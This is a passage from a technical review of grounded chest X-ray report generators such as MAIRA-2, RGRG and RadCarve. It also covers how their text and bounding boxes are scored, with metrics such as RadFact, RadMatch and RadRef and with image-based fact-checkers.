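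The comparison also helps show whether writing boxes makes MAIRA-2's text worse. On PadChest-GR there was no sign of harm, with a text-only F1 of 53.89% for grounded reports and 53.69% for ordinary ones. But Yang and colleagues found a clear drop on 32,711 images from MIMIC-CXR, where the F1 over all 14 disease labels was 0.526 for ordinary reports and 0.461 for grounded ones. The boxes may not have caused this drop, because none of MAIRA-2's grounded training reports came from MIMIC-CXR, and in grounded mode the model may have followed the reporting habits of other hospitals.

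### Regions first, then the text

A system can also choose regions of the image first and then write text from each one. Tanida and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with RGRG. According to Yang and colleagues, RGRG locates the regions of the chest, selects the ones worth describing, and writes a separate text for each using only that region's visual features.

Many sentences are about more than one region, so to train RGRG, its developers had to assign each one to every region it mentions. "The lungs are clear" became a training text for each lung, although neither lung alone can show that both are clear.

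Two later systems differ from RGRG mainly in how they select regions. ChEX uses a classifier to filter a list of anatomical regions, removing those that need no description. CURE (2026) has a mode that locates and describes every region on a fixed list, whatever the image shows. Yang and colleagues point out that a longer list makes such a report more complete but less precise. CURE can also write grounded reports as MAIRA-2 does. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, CURE used both modes and took 65 seconds per report, while MAIRA-2 took about five.

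Yang and colleagues designed their own system, RadCarve (2026), for sentences that involve several regions. It first decides which groups of regions to write about and then writes one passage for each group. The first part, the planner, works as follows:

1. A detector locates up to 29 anatomical regions, and the planner receives visual features for each of them as well as for the image as a whole.
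2. The planner has 12 slots, each of which can become one passage. For every slot, it estimates the probability that the passage should exist and the probability that each region belongs to it.
3. It adds up the features of the regions, weighted by these probabilities: c_t = Σᵣ a_tr v_r. Here a_tr is the probability that region r belongs to passage t, and v_r stands for the region's features. A region that the detector has not found counts as zero.
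4. It uses the sum to update the slot and estimates both kinds of probability again, for a total of six rounds.

If a slot's current estimate is the left lung, for example, and the right lung also looks likely, the next estimate takes both into account. After the last round, the planner drops the slots it classifies as unnecessary. A small language model then writes each passage without access to the others, and a program joins the passages and removes repeated sentences.

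The text depends on more than the chosen regions, because the language model receives both their features and the final state of the slot, which carries information from the whole image. Grouping the regions still affects which findings are reported. When Yang and colleagues split the groups into single regions and retrained the language model, recall over the 14 disease labels fell from 0.507 to 0.393, while precision hardly changed. Without the groups, the system left out more findings but did not invent many more.

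#### Scoring the text only if the regions are right

A system might write a plausible sentence about the left lung without using that part of the image. Yang and colleagues introduced complete-pair gating to make such text less likely to earn credit. They gave each system the names of the regions and had it both locate and describe them. If the system's box for any of these regions had an IoU below 0.5, they scored the text as blank. For example, a system that locates the right lung with an IoU of 0.8 and the left with 0.45 gets no credit for a passage about both lungs, even if every word is correct.

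Over 156,540 passages, RadCarve passed this test 76.4% of the time, RGRG 75.9%, CURE 72.0% and ChEX 19.2%. RadCarve's text score, which compares the facts in the two passages, was 0.576, against 0.526 for RGRG. Since both systems passed almost equally often, the difference must come mainly from what they wrote. ChEX's text score of 0.107 is a poor measure of its writing, because most of its passages counted as blank.

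The gate tests only whether a system can find the anatomy, so for "nodule in the right upper lung", a correct box around the upper zone of the right lung would pass whether or not it contained a nodule. If there were no nodule, only the comparison with the reference text would reveal the error. Yang and colleagues state that passing does not prove that the image supports the text, and CURE passed for 29% of the passages even when the image was entirely black.

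#### Matching each passage to its regions

In normal use, nobody tells the system which regions to describe, so Yang and colleagues ran a second test on 31,271 images in which RadCarve, RGRG and ChEX had to choose the regions themselves. They paired each system's passages with the reference passages by text similarity alone. For each pair, they divided the number of regions the two passages shared by the total number of distinct regions in the two sets, and counted the pair as correct if the result was at least 0.5. The F1 over these pairs, called the binding F1, measures how well a system connects its text to the right regions.

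| System | Precision | Recall | Binding F1 | Passages per reference passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadCarve | 0.419 | 0.489 | 0.451 | 1.17 |
| RGRG | 0.127 | 0.337 | 0.185 | 2.65 |
| ChEX | 0.079 | 0.102 | 0.089 | 1.29 |

RadCarve's lead is large, but the test suits its design. RGRG and ChEX assign only one region to each passage. If the reference has two regions, one correct region scores exactly 0.5, which just passes. If it has three or more, the highest possible score is one third, so RGRG and ChEX must fail on the roughly one quarter of reference passages with at least three regions. This explains only part of the gap, since RGRG could still achieve a recall of about three quarters and its actual recall is well below that. When Yang and colleagues ignored the text and paired passages by region alone, RGRG did better than RadCarve on passages about a single region, with a mean overlap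 of 0.729 against 0.415, but RadCarve was well ahead on the others.

A report can also have a high binding F1 when some of its text is false. The pairing has no minimum similarity, so a passage about a nonexistent nodule may be paired with any reference passage that is still unpaired. If the radiologist had described a scar in the right upper lung, for example, the nodule passage could be paired with the scar passage and count as correct because both belong to the same region.

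RGRG, ChEX and RadCarve could avoid the false nodule by not writing about the right upper lung. CURE can't do this because its list is fixed. However, RadCarve's planner is weakest for such regions. The right upper zone is one of 12 regions that Yang and colleagues singled out as difficult, and the planner's F1 was 0.296 for passages confined to these regions, compared with 0.649 for passages that involve none of them. The planner also selects only which regions get a passage and doesn't restrict what the passage can claim. If the right upper lung does need a description, perhaps because of a scar, the language model can still write "nodule", and the only later step removes repeated sentences. The box would then cover the whole upper zone of the lung, so a radiologist checking the claim would have to search a much larger area than with a MAIRA-2 box.

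## Checking each sentence and box against a reference report

The grounding and spatial scores quoted above for MAIRA-2 and MedGrounder come from RadFact, which Bannur and colleagues developed together with MAIRA-2. RadFact compares a generated report with the reference report, without using the image, and separately scores false text, missing text and misplaced boxes.

### How RadFact checks the text

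RadFact needs each report as a list of sentences with one finding each. Grounded reports already have this form, but GPT-4 must first split ordinary reports, following the same instructions that Bannur and colleagues used to prepare their training data. Those instructions exclude speculation about the diagnosis, and radiologists usually mention pneumonia as a possible explanation for something they see. As a result, splitting reports from MIMIC-CXR removed more than 96% of the mentions of pneumonia, while over 90% of the mentions of atelectasis and of an enlarged heart remained. When RadFact scores ordinary reports, GPT-4 will therefore often have removed an unsupported remark that an opacity suggests pneumonia before the check begins.

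A language model then receives one sentence from one report and all the sentences from the other, and classifies whether those sentences make the single sentence true, a relation called entailment. It must first list the sentences that support its classification, called the evidence. Bannur and colleagues found that asking for the evidence first made the classifications more accurate. They normally use Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and include ten worked examples in the prompt.

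In one of these examples, the list contains "There is persistent consolidation in the left lung base", and the sentence to check is "Left basilar consolidation is present", so the correct label is "entailed". If the two sentences were swapped, the label would be "not entailed", because "persistent" adds that the consolidation was there before. A sentence that the other report neither confirms nor contradicts also counts as not entailed. RadFact therefore treats a finding the radiologist didn't mention the same as one the radiologist explicitly ruled out.

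RadFact can use several sentences together as evidence. "Left pleural effusion" and "right pleural effusion" together entail "bilateral pleural effusions", though neither does alone. The bilateral sentence also entails each of the one-sided ones. RadFact therefore doesn't need to pair the sentences of the two reports one to one, which would penalize a draft for dividing up its findings differently from the reference.

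The language model checks every generated sentence against the reference report and every reference sentence against the generated report. This gives two scores:

logical precision = entailed generated sentences / all generated sentences

logical recall = entailed reference sentences / all reference sentences

The approach builds on FActScore, a method for general text that checks each generated statement against a single trusted source such as Wikipedia. FActScore does not check the source's statements against the generated text, so it would not reveal omissions.

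### How RadFact checks the boxes

The evidence also determines which boxes to compare. Suppose B is the set of pixels inside a sentence's boxes, and E is the set of pixels inside the boxes of all its evidence sentences. The sentence passes the spatial check if

|B ∩ E| / |B| ≥ 0.5,

that is, if at least half of its marked area lies within the evidence area. Unlike IoU, this measure depends on which report is being checked. If a generated box is four times the size of the reference box and contains it completely, only a quarter of the generated box lies within the evidence, so it fails when RadFact calculates precision. For recall, RadFact asks how much of the reference box lies within the generated one. The answer is all of it, so the reference sentence passes.

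Bannur and colleagues justify the rule by analogy with logic. Saying that a finding covers a larger region is a stronger claim, so it entails the same claim about any smaller region inside it. This makes sense for an opacity that fills its box, but less sense for a small nodule. A box around the entire lung locates the nodule more vaguely than a tight box does, yet it would still count toward recall.

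Two further scores combine the spatial check with the text:

grounding precision = boxed generated sentences that pass both checks / boxed generated sentences with entailed text

spatial precision = boxed generated sentences that pass both checks / all boxed generated sentences

For grounding recall and spatial recall, the two reports change places. The only difference between grounding and spatial precision is the denominator, so

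spatial precision = grounding precision × share of boxed sentences with entailed text.

Grounding precision measures how well a system places boxes for findings it has described correctly. Spatial precision is the chance that a sentence with a box is right in both text and location, judged against the reference report. Spatial precision is therefore closer to what a person reading the draft needs to know.

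### Scoring the invented case

In the invented case, logical precision and recall are both three out of four, as in the earlier count by sentence. Suppose the effusion boxes match well, but the generated heart box contains the whole reference heart box and is so large that the reference box fills only 40% of it.

| Score | Sentences counted | Sentences that pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical precision | All four generated | Effusion, heart, no pneumothorax | 3/4 |
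| Logical recall | All four in the reference | Effusion, heart, no pneumothorax | 3/4 |
| Grounding precision | Effusion, heart | Effusion | 1/2 |
| Grounding recall | Effusion, heart | Effusion, heart | 2/2 |
| Spatial precision | Effusion, heart, nodule | Effusion | 1/3 |
| Spatial recall | Effusion, heart, fracture | Effusion, heart | 2/3 |

The false nodule lowers logical precision and spatial precision. Without it, logical precision would be 3/3 and spatial precision 1/2, while grounding precision would still be 1/2. The position of the nodule's box doesn't affect any of the scores, because RadFact has already rejected the text.

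### MAIRA-2's first scores

Bannur and colleagues reported these results for MAIRA-2 on the two test sets for grounded reports, in per cent:

| Score | GR-Bench precision | GR-Bench recall | PadChest-GR precision | PadChest-GR recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 74.1 | 72.8 | 56.0 | 51.4 |
| Grounding | 68.8 | 90.6 | 80.2 | 76.6 |
| Spatial | 33.5 | 34.2 | 37.1 | 23.8 |

On both datasets, spatial precision is at most about half of grounding precision, mostly because of boxes attached to sentences that the reference report does not confirm. As calculated earlier, RadFact accepted the text of only about half of MAIRA-2's boxed sentences on GR-Bench. On PadChest-GR, it accepted about 46%.

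The recall figures look worse when treated in the same way. Dividing spatial recall by grounding recall suggests that MAIRA-2's reports entailed only about 38% of the boxed reference findings on GR-Bench and 31% on PadChest-GR, though these figures are rough because scores averaged over reports need not divide exactly. So MAIRA-2 missed or misdescribed more than half of the abnormalities a radiologist would want to see marked. Its logical recall of 72.8% on GR-Bench therefore comes largely from sentences without boxes, such as "No pneumothorax".

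The large gap between grounding precision and grounding recall on GR-Bench suggests that MAIRA-2's boxes usually contain the reference boxes but often extend well beyond them. Bannur and colleagues confirmed this by giving the model the correct sentences and having it add only the boxes. On GR-Bench, 68.7% of the area it marked lay within the reference boxes, and it covered 84.1% of the reference area. This is expected of a model trained mostly on GR-1, which has larger boxes. On PadChest-GR, the two figures were much closer, at 63.5% and 66.9%.

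Grounding precision can rise when a model gets worse. When Bannur and colleagues trained an earlier variant of MAIRA-2 on grounded reports without the ordinary ones, logical precision on GR-Bench fell from 73.5% to 68.9% and logical recall from 72.4% to 64.9%, but grounding precision rose from 68.2% to 74.3%. The intervals around the two grounding precision figures overlap slightly, so the rise may be partly chance. Bannur and colleagues suggest that the weaker model got fewer sentences right but placed the boxes for those sentences correctly more often. Grounding scores should therefore always be read together with logical scores.

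Scores from different datasets are hard to compare. MAIRA-2's logical precision for ordinary reports was 52.9% on MIMIC-CXR but 71.4% on IU-Xray, a public collection not seen in training. Bannur and colleagues note that IU-Xray may be easier. They attribute the lower precision on PadChest-GR to its shorter reports, which contain fewer sentences that could confirm a draft. They think recall may be lower there because the Indication sections are missing, which gives a model less information about which absent findings to report.

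### Why a radiologist accepted more sentences than RadFact did

In the review described earlier, a thoracic radiologist accepted 91% of MAIRA-2's sentences (123 of 135) unchanged. The 20 reports were a random sample from GR-Bench, where MAIRA-2's RadFact logical precision was 74.1%. Chance could explain part of this 17-point difference, but probably not all of it. If the sentences were independent, the 95% interval around the radiologist's figure would be about 86% to 96%. Sentences from the same report are not fully independent, so the interval is somewhat wider.

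Errors by the language model explain some of the gap. It gets about 92% of its decisions right. If it is equally likely to err in either direction, and p is the true share of entailed sentences, RadFact will on average report

0.92p + 0.08(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.84p.

A flawless report would then score only 92%, and a score of 74.1% corresponds to a true share of about 79%, which leaves roughly 12 points.

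Much of the rest probably comes from what each sentence was compared with. The radiologist judged each sentence against the X-rays and looked at the reference report only afterwards, as additional context. A correct sentence about something the reference omits would therefore pass the review but fail RadFact. The instructions also asked for clinically necessary edits, a looser criterion than strict entailment. In another GR-Bench example, MAIRA-2 added that the shape of the aorta was compatible with hypertension. The reference did not mention this, but radiologists considered the addition acceptable. A radiologist editing a finished draft may also leave in a doubtful sentence that they would not have written.

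RadFact also indicated more omissions than the radiologist did. The radiologist added 12 sentences to the 135 that MAIRA-2 had written, whereas RadFact found that more than a quarter of the reference sentences on GR-Bench had no support in the generated reports. A radiologist may see no need to add a sentence that another radiologist would have included.

The review also found errors that RadFact cannot detect. Two reports stated that the bones were intact and then described degenerative changes or loss of bone density. RadFact checks each sentence separately, so it misses contradictions between sentences in the same report. The radiologist rated two of the 25 corrections as significant for treatment, and both were for omissions. One was an area of abnormal lung that needed treatment, and the other was a set of fresh rib fractures that explained the patient's chest pain. Omitting those fractures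 lowers a report's RadFact score as much as omitting the sentence "No pneumothorax".

The cases were fairly simple, five of them normal, and the radiologist read them on a web page without the tools of a clinical workstation. The radiologist likened the drafts to the work of a junior to mid-level trainee, which a senior colleague would have to check. The review covered only the text, so the 91% does not apply to the boxes.

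### How well RadFact agrees with radiologists

Bannur and colleagues tested both the language model's individual decisions and the overall scores. Llama 3 was right on 92.0% of the individual decisions and GPT-4 on 93.2%. They considered the difference negligible, since Llama 3 took 17 seconds per report and GPT-4 took 27. Llama 3 also has a practical advantage because it is an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers. Xu and colleagues point out that evaluation with GPT models can be expensive, can give inconsistent results and raises privacy concerns when the reports are clinical.

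An accuracy of 92% is good enough to compare averages over many reports, but not to certify a single report. Bannur and colleagues count six or seven decisions in an average report. If errors are independent, the chance that every decision is correct is about 58%.

For the overall scores they used ReXVal, a public set of radiologists' error counts for 50 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR, each with its reference report and four candidate reports. Six board-certified radiologists counted six types of error in all 200 candidates: false findings, omissions, wrong locations, wrong severity, comparisons that should not be there and missing comparisons. The candidates are real reports on other patients, not the output of report generators, and were retrieved because they scored highly against the reference on one of four automatic measures.

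The Kendall correlation between RadFact's logical F1 and the radiologists' error counts was 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.66. This correlation is the share of report pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.59 means that the two measures ranked the same report as better in about four out of five pairs. For clinically significant errors alone, the correlation was 0.62.

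#### Comparing reports on the same X-ray

A later analysis of ReXVal makes those figures look less impressive. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) found in *RadRef* that report length alone has a correlation of 0.546 with the number of errors when all studies are pooled. Longer reports contain more statements that can be wrong, and complicated cases tend to have longer reports. A measure can therefore seem to track report quality when it mostly tracks case difficulty. BLEU, for example, put 70.7% of the pooled pairs in the right order, but only 45.1% of the pairs in which both reports were about the same X-ray, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

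Pooling can also make a measure look worse, as it did with BLEU on the drafts that Xu and colleagues collected. Either way, the fair test is to compare reports on the same X-ray, which is also the choice a developer faces when deciding between two systems. Schwartz and colleagues did this for ReXVal, where four candidates per study give up to 300 pairs. Their results, in per cent of pairs ranked correctly, exclude ties:

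| Measure | False findings | Omissions | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadFact | 76.9 | 55.8 | 72.6 |
| GREEN | 71.4 | 68.5 | 73.9 |
| CRIMSON | 77.7 | 68.7 | 76.9 |
| BLEU-4 | 42.2 | 49.1 | 45.1 |

RadFact is among the best measures for false findings, but its 55.8% for omissions is not significantly better than chance. GREEN and CRIMSON, another measure that relies on a language model, both do much better on omissions. RadFact's Kendall correlation for the two error types combined was 0.36, well below the original 0.59. Removing length effects does not explain the whole drop, because Schwartz and colleagues also counted only two of the six error types and ran RadFact with GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model than the two Bannur and colleagues had tested. They were also introducing a competing measure, which checks reports against the image, but RadFact did well enough on false findings that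 bias in the setup is unlikely to explain its weaker results.

Schwartz and colleagues do not explain the weak result for omissions. One possible reason is that they used a single score for each measure, so a report with few omissions but several false findings may have a low F1 even if its recall is high. Another is that RadFact gives every reference sentence the same weight. A candidate report that leaves out four statements of normal anatomy loses more recall than one that leaves out a fracture, but a radiologist counting omissions would probably mark only the fracture.

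#### Reports written by models

ReXVal is also limited as a test for generated reports because its false findings were usually true of some other patient. Such findings often appear in reports of this kind, so they may be easier to recognize than sentences a model has written. Schwartz and colleagues therefore had two radiologists mark errors in 100 model-generated reports, half from MAIRA-2 and half from LLaVA-Rad, another chest X-ray system. They then compared reports across different X-rays.

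On this set, RadFact ranked false findings correctly in 57.6% of pairs by one radiologist's counts and 58.0% by the other's, neither distinguishable from chance. CRIMSON reached 75.8% and 76.0%. For omissions, RadFact got 60.6% and 57.0%, only the first significantly above chance. The radiologists did not agree closely with each other. One radiologist's false-finding counts predicted the other's ranking in 71.0% of pairs in one direction and 57.5% in the other.

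The radiologists in this study judged the reports against the X-ray, which puts any measure that relies on the reference report at a disadvantage. But CRIMSON relies on the same reference and did much better, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Part of it may be how RadFact treats normal statements. If a draft adds that the bones are intact and the reference does not mention bones, RadFact counts the sentence as unsupported. CRIMSON considers only abnormal findings, and no radiologist would call the sentence a false finding unless the bones were abnormal. The result is far from final, because the study covered only 100 reports and agreement between readers was so uneven. Still, this study is a more relevant test than ReXVal of whether RadFact catches plausible inventions, and RadFact did not repeat its strong ReXVal performance here.

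### When the reference report is incomplete or wrong

RadFact compares text with text, so it is only as reliable as the reference report. If the nodule in the invented case were real and the radiologist had overlooked it, all six scores would be the same. RadFact can't distinguish a system that invents a nodule from one that finds a nodule the radiologist missed.

Bannur and colleagues had radiologists comment on selected GR-Bench cases, and several of MAIRA-2's sentences were correct although the reference did not mention the finding. One described a deformity of the breastbone that was clearly visible only from the side, and another described overinflated lungs. RadFact had no evidence for either. In a further case, the reference placed a slight compression fracture at T1, at the top of the chest, but the reviewing radiologists saw it at L1, just below the chest, and suspected a typing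 error. A draft that correctly placed it at L1 would have failed the check.

Comparison with a reference report misses errors that both reports share. If the radiologist had also reported the false nodule, the generated sentence would be entailed, and a box in a similar place would pass as well. The comparison also misses shared omissions, as Schwartz and colleagues point out. In one GR-Bench case, both reports omitted a sideways curvature of the spine visible on the frontal X-ray. In another, both omitted that the patient's organs were mirror-reversed, with the heart on the right. Logical precision for that case was 100%, even though MAIRA-2 had also described the aorta as "unchanged" when there was no earlier study to compare. Because systems learn from radiologists' reports, they are likely to pick up the same habits of omission, so shared omissions may be more common than chance would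 suggest.

The reference boxes cause similar problems. In one case, MAIRA-2 described scarring or collapsed tissue in two lobes of the right lung, and the reference confirmed it. The reviewing radiologist considered MAIRA-2's box slightly too large but acceptable and the reference boxes slightly too narrow, yet grounding precision was zero. The reference sentence also mentioned the left lung, which MAIRA-2 had left out, so it entailed MAIRA-2's sentence but was not entailed by it. Grounding recall could not be calculated because no boxed reference finding was entailed. In another case, the reference boxes for an effusion and an abnormality at the base of the left lung were so small that MAIRA-2's boxes failed, although the radiologist judged its effusion box appropriate.

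### Grading errors by type and severity

RadFact has only two labels, entailed and not entailed. A draft that correctly reports a pneumothorax but doesn't mention that it has shrunk gets no credit for the reference sentence, just like a draft that misses the pneumothorax entirely. Bannur and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) also criticize RadFact in *RadMatch* because its labels don't show the type of error or its clinical significance. Their alternative, also called RadMatch, compares reports in three steps.

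1. A language model extracts the findings from each report separately. For each finding it records whether it is normal or abnormal, the side of the body, any change and any measurements, and assigns one of four levels of significance: critical, urgent, notable or routine.
2. The language model groups findings from the two reports that concern the same structure and the same abnormality, even if the reports disagree about them. A program checks that every finding is either in a group or on the list of unmatched findings, and repeats the step if one is missing.
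3. Fixed rules and the language model grade the differences within each group as major or minor, on ten attributes such as location, severity and certainty.

RadMatch's main score is the number of errors per report that it rates as notable or higher. If the reference reports moderate pulmonary oedema and the draft rules it out, RadMatch counts one error, while RadFact counts one failure for precision and another for recall. In RadMatch, the significance of a negative finding depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. Leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error if the scan was ordered to look for an embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), but leaving out or adding a routine statement of normality is not an error. In the invented case, RadMatch would list the fracture as missing and the nodule as unsupported, giving two significant errors if it rates both as notable or higher. It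 works only on text, so it does not score the boxes.

Corbière and colleagues report that RadMatch has a Kendall correlation of 0.79 with the radiologists' error counts on ReXVal, close to the 0.81 previously reported between radiologists. On RadPref, where three radiologists compared pairs of candidate reports, RadMatch reached 0.63 for significant errors, while RadFact, the best of the earlier measures, reached 0.53. The ReXVal figure is open to the same objection as RadFact's 0.59, because it comes from pooled studies and error counts naturally grow with report length.

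The three steps did not improve agreement by themselves. When Corbière and colleagues asked the same language model for the number of significant errors in a single request, the correlation on ReXVal was 0.81. The steps do add a record of each decision that a person can check. Three radiologists reviewed 1,091 of these decisions from 60 studies, most of them CT scans, and confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors. They agreed less often with the severity ratings, keeping the significant rating for 75 of the 100 errors to which RadMatch had given it. Radiologists also disagree among themselves about significance. When radiologists annotated a new set of CT reports for Corbière and colleagues, the correlation between readers was 0.69 for all errors but 0.40 for significant ones.

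To put RadMatch scores in context, Corbière and colleagues also compared each system with a template that describes a normal patient and is used unchanged for every study. On MIMIC-CXR, the template had 2.53 significant errors per report, compared with 2.28 for MAIRA-2 and 2.08 for the best system, CheXagent-2. By this measure, using the image spared MAIRA-2 only a quarter of an error per report. On CT, 38 of 41 combinations of system and dataset did significantly worse than the template because the systems added more unsupported findings than correct ones.

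Some of those unsupported findings clearly did not come from the image. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis in 57% of the scans whose reference mentioned it and in 49% of those whose reference did not. Merlin, a system for abdominal CT, reported a removed uterus in 86% of the patients whose reference report described a prostate.

RadMatch still treats any abnormality that the reference report does not mention as absent, so a true finding that the radiologist left out counts as an error. Corbière and colleagues estimated how much this could affect their CT results. On two of the datasets, even the most favourable system would perform as well as the template only if 43% to 69% of its unsupported findings were not errors.

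## Checking a sentence against the image when no reference report exists

RadFact and RadMatch need a report written by a radiologist. This works for testing a system on old cases, but for a new patient the hospital has only the X-ray, the reason for the examination and the draft. A check at this stage must be reference-free, with evidence from either the image or the model that wrote the draft, and researchers have tried both.

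### Classifiers trained on invented errors

Mahmood, Machado Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking of AI-Generated Reports*, built what they describe as the first checker to use the image. Given an X-ray and one sentence, it classifies the sentence as real or fake. To train it, they made false sentences from 2,557 reports in a public collection from Indiana University. They altered each report by adding a sentence about a finding it did not mention, replacing a true sentence with a false one, and reversing a statement, for example from "there is a pneumothorax" to "there is no pneumothorax".

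CLIP turns the X-ray and the sentence into 512 numbers each, using two networks trained to give matching pictures and texts similar lists of numbers. The checker joins the two lists and passes them to a linear classifier. The checker was right on 84.2% of the test pairs, while always answering "real" would have been right on about 72%.

However, a linear classifier only adds up weighted numbers, so its score has the form

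score = w₁ · (image numbers) + w₂ · (sentence numbers) + b.

The image and the sentence never interact in this formula. If "there is a pneumothorax" scores higher than "there is no pneumothorax" on one X-ray, it does so on every X-ray, because the image can only raise or lower the scores of all sentences together. The classifier therefore cannot check whether a sentence fits a particular image. It can learn which sentences are usually fake, because the real sentences in the training data included many stock phrases, while the fake ones came from findings picked at random. Mahmood and colleagues also tried neural networks, which can combine the two inputs, but these performed about the same.

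They then used the checker to delete the sentences it classified as fake from 198 reports written by an existing generator. By their measure of similarity to the radiologist's report, 60 reports improved, 83 got worse and 55 stayed the same. The 16.1% improvement they published is (60 + 55 − 83)/198, which counts the unchanged reports as successes.

#### Adding the location

The group's next checker, which Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues (2024) describe in *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports*, works on findings instead of sentences. One program reduces a sentence to a short label such as "yes, oedema", and another draws boxes around 36 parts of the chest. A finding gets the box of the part that the report says it is in. The invented errors are again of three kinds:

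- **Reversal.** "Yes, oedema" becomes "no, oedema", and all four coordinates of the box become zero.
- **Relocation.** The finding stays the same, but its box moves to a place where that finding occurs in some other X-ray.
- **Substitution.** A finding the report does not mention, such as a lung cyst, replaces the true one.

From about 1.6 million real pairs of finding and location, this produced 27 million false ones. One part of the training objective adjusts the image and text encoders so that an X-ray's numbers are close to those of its true findings and far from those of the false ones. For a true finding f, it lowers

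−log [ exp(s_f / τ) / Σₖ exp(s_k / τ) ],

where s measures the similarity between the image and a finding, the sum runs over the false findings k for the same X-ray, and τ is a constant. A small network with a nonlinear step, trained together with the encoders, takes both lists of numbers and outputs five values: the four coordinates of a box and a value E for whether the finding is real. Unlike the linear classifier, this network can respond to the combination of image and finding.

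For the false nodule in the invented case, the input would be the X-ray and "yes, nodule". If E is low, the checker reports an error. It also compares its own box with the anatomical box for the right upper lung, the location named in the sentence. The procedure does not use the box that the report generator drew.

The relocated examples are a problem for this design because the network's input does not include the location. A true oedema and its relocated copies therefore have the same input but opposite labels. The value E cannot separate them, so a misplaced finding can show up only as a poor match between the two boxes.

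*Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) presents the same model with the same accuracy figures and adds a comparison with MAIRA-2. The "always fake" column below shows how often a checker would be right if it rejected every finding, assuming the test sets have the same mix of real and false findings as the full datasets.

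| Test set | Accuracy of the 2023 classifier (%) | Accuracy of the new checker (%) | Always "fake" (%) | Mean IoU of the new checker | Mean IoU of MAIRA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest ImaGenome | 84 | 92 | 85 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| MS-CXR | 78 | 94 | 92 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| ChestX-ray8 | 81 | 92 | 87 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| VinDr-CXR | 83 | 90 | 73 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

On MS-CXR, the checker scores 94%, only about two points more than it would by rejecting every finding. The margin is wide only on VinDr-CXR, where false findings make up a smaller share of the findings. MAIRA-2's IoU falls furthest behind on Chest ImaGenome, where the boxes mark anatomy, whereas MAIRA-2 learned to draw boxes around findings.

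### From invented errors to real ones

A random substitution is often easy to reject. Few X-rays show anything resembling a lung cyst, so a checker can do well by learning which findings are rare. Generators make more plausible mistakes, adding findings that are common in similar patients or misreading a real shadow on the image. High accuracy on invented errors is therefore only indirect evidence that a checker will catch the false nodule.

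The 2025 paper's main result supports using the checker to rank generators, but it provides little evidence about whether to trust the checker's decision on one sentence. Seven generators wrote reports for X-rays from the four datasets, and Mahmood and colleagues calculated an error score for each report twice, once with their checker and once with the true findings and locations. The two scores had a concordance of 0.997, where 1 is perfect agreement. But this figure can be reproduced from the 28 averages they list, one for each generator on each dataset, so it measures agreement between averages. Averages can agree even when individual decisions are wrong. If 20 of 100 findings are false and the checker rejects 20 others, all of them true, the average error rate is exactly right even though every rejection is wrong.

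The correction experiment in the 2024 paper is better evidence. Mahmood and colleagues removed the words for each rejected finding from reports by six generators on 439 X-rays, then had a language model turn the remaining fragments into proper sentences. The corrected reports scored 36% to 45% higher on average when compared with the radiologists' reports. For example, RGRG's score for the match in medical terms and the relations between them rose from 0.529 to 0.741. Removing findings at random should not have this effect, so the checker must have caught many real errors. However, the X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, which is also the source of the largest training set, and deleting false findings cannot restore those a generator omitted.

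The corrected text can also be harder to check. In one example, the checker rejected a reported left-sided pleural effusion, and the language model changed the sentence to say that "an abnormality was found". The new sentence gives neither the type of abnormality nor its location, so a reader can't verify it against the image.

For CT, *EviGround-CT* (2026) links each generated sentence to a region of the scan. In one example, the reference describes a "focal consolidative density" and the generated sentence describes an "air-space opacity" in the same lobe, and the two masks overlap. On scans from ReXGroundingCT, the Dice score for this check was 0.286, equivalent to an IoU of about 0.17. It fell to 0.148 when the part that marks the region no longer received the text, so the words affect where the mask goes. Masks with this little overlap can show roughly where a finding is, but they can't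 reliably outline a small one.

### RadRef: comparing claims with what a second model reports

RadRef, the measure Schwartz and colleagues developed, uses existing vision-language models, which take an image and text and produce text, to estimate what the X-ray shows. It then compares the draft with these estimates. The procedure has four steps and needs no invented errors.

1. For each of 69 findings from the Chest ImaGenome vocabulary, a program puts two questions to MedGemma-27B: whether the finding is present, and whether the chest is free of it. If the probabilities of "yes" are p and a, the first estimate is I = ½(p + 1 − a). A model that tends to answer "yes" to everything gives similar values for p and a, and so an estimate near one half.
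2. A second model, RadVLM-7B, describes the X-ray five times without a prompt about any particular finding. If the share of descriptions that mention the finding is higher than I, that share replaces I. Schwartz and colleagues call the result the belief.
3. A language model reads the draft and records whether it asserts, denies or does not mention each finding.
4. A fixed rule scores each claim against the belief.

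The rule comes from the Brier score, which penalizes a forecast by its squared error. The rule treats an assertion as a forecast of 1, a denial as a forecast of 0 and silence as a forecast of ½. If the belief is I, the expected penalty is 1 − I for an assertion and I for a denial. Silence always has a penalty of ¼, because a forecast of ½ is off by ½ whether the finding is present or absent. RadRef scores each claim by how much it improves on silence.

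Suppose p is 0.2 and a is 0.9 for the false nodule, and none of the five descriptions mentions a nodule. The belief is then ½(0.2 + 1 − 0.9) = 0.15.

| What the draft does | Rule | Score at a belief of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts a nodule | I − ¾ | −0.60 |
| Denies a nodule | ¼ − I | +0.10 |
| Does not mention nodules | 0 | 0 |

An assertion earns credit only if the belief is above ¾, and a denial only if it is below ¼. Asserting the false nodule clearly loses credit. If two of the five descriptions had mentioned a nodule, the belief would have risen to 0.4 and the loss would have shrunk to 0.35.

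RadRef then weights the scores by confidence and by the finding's relevance to the reason for the examination, and divides the total by a maximum for that X-ray. The relevance value ranges from 1 for the finding the doctor wants to check to 0.1 for an unrelated one, and RadRef squares it. A false nodule classed as incidental has a value of 0.3, so it counts only 9% as much as it would if the doctor had ordered the X-ray to look for nodules.

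A second score, RadRef-FF, counts only false findings, which are those the draft asserts despite a belief below ¼. The nodule therefore adds one, but it would add nothing if the descriptions mentioned it twice.

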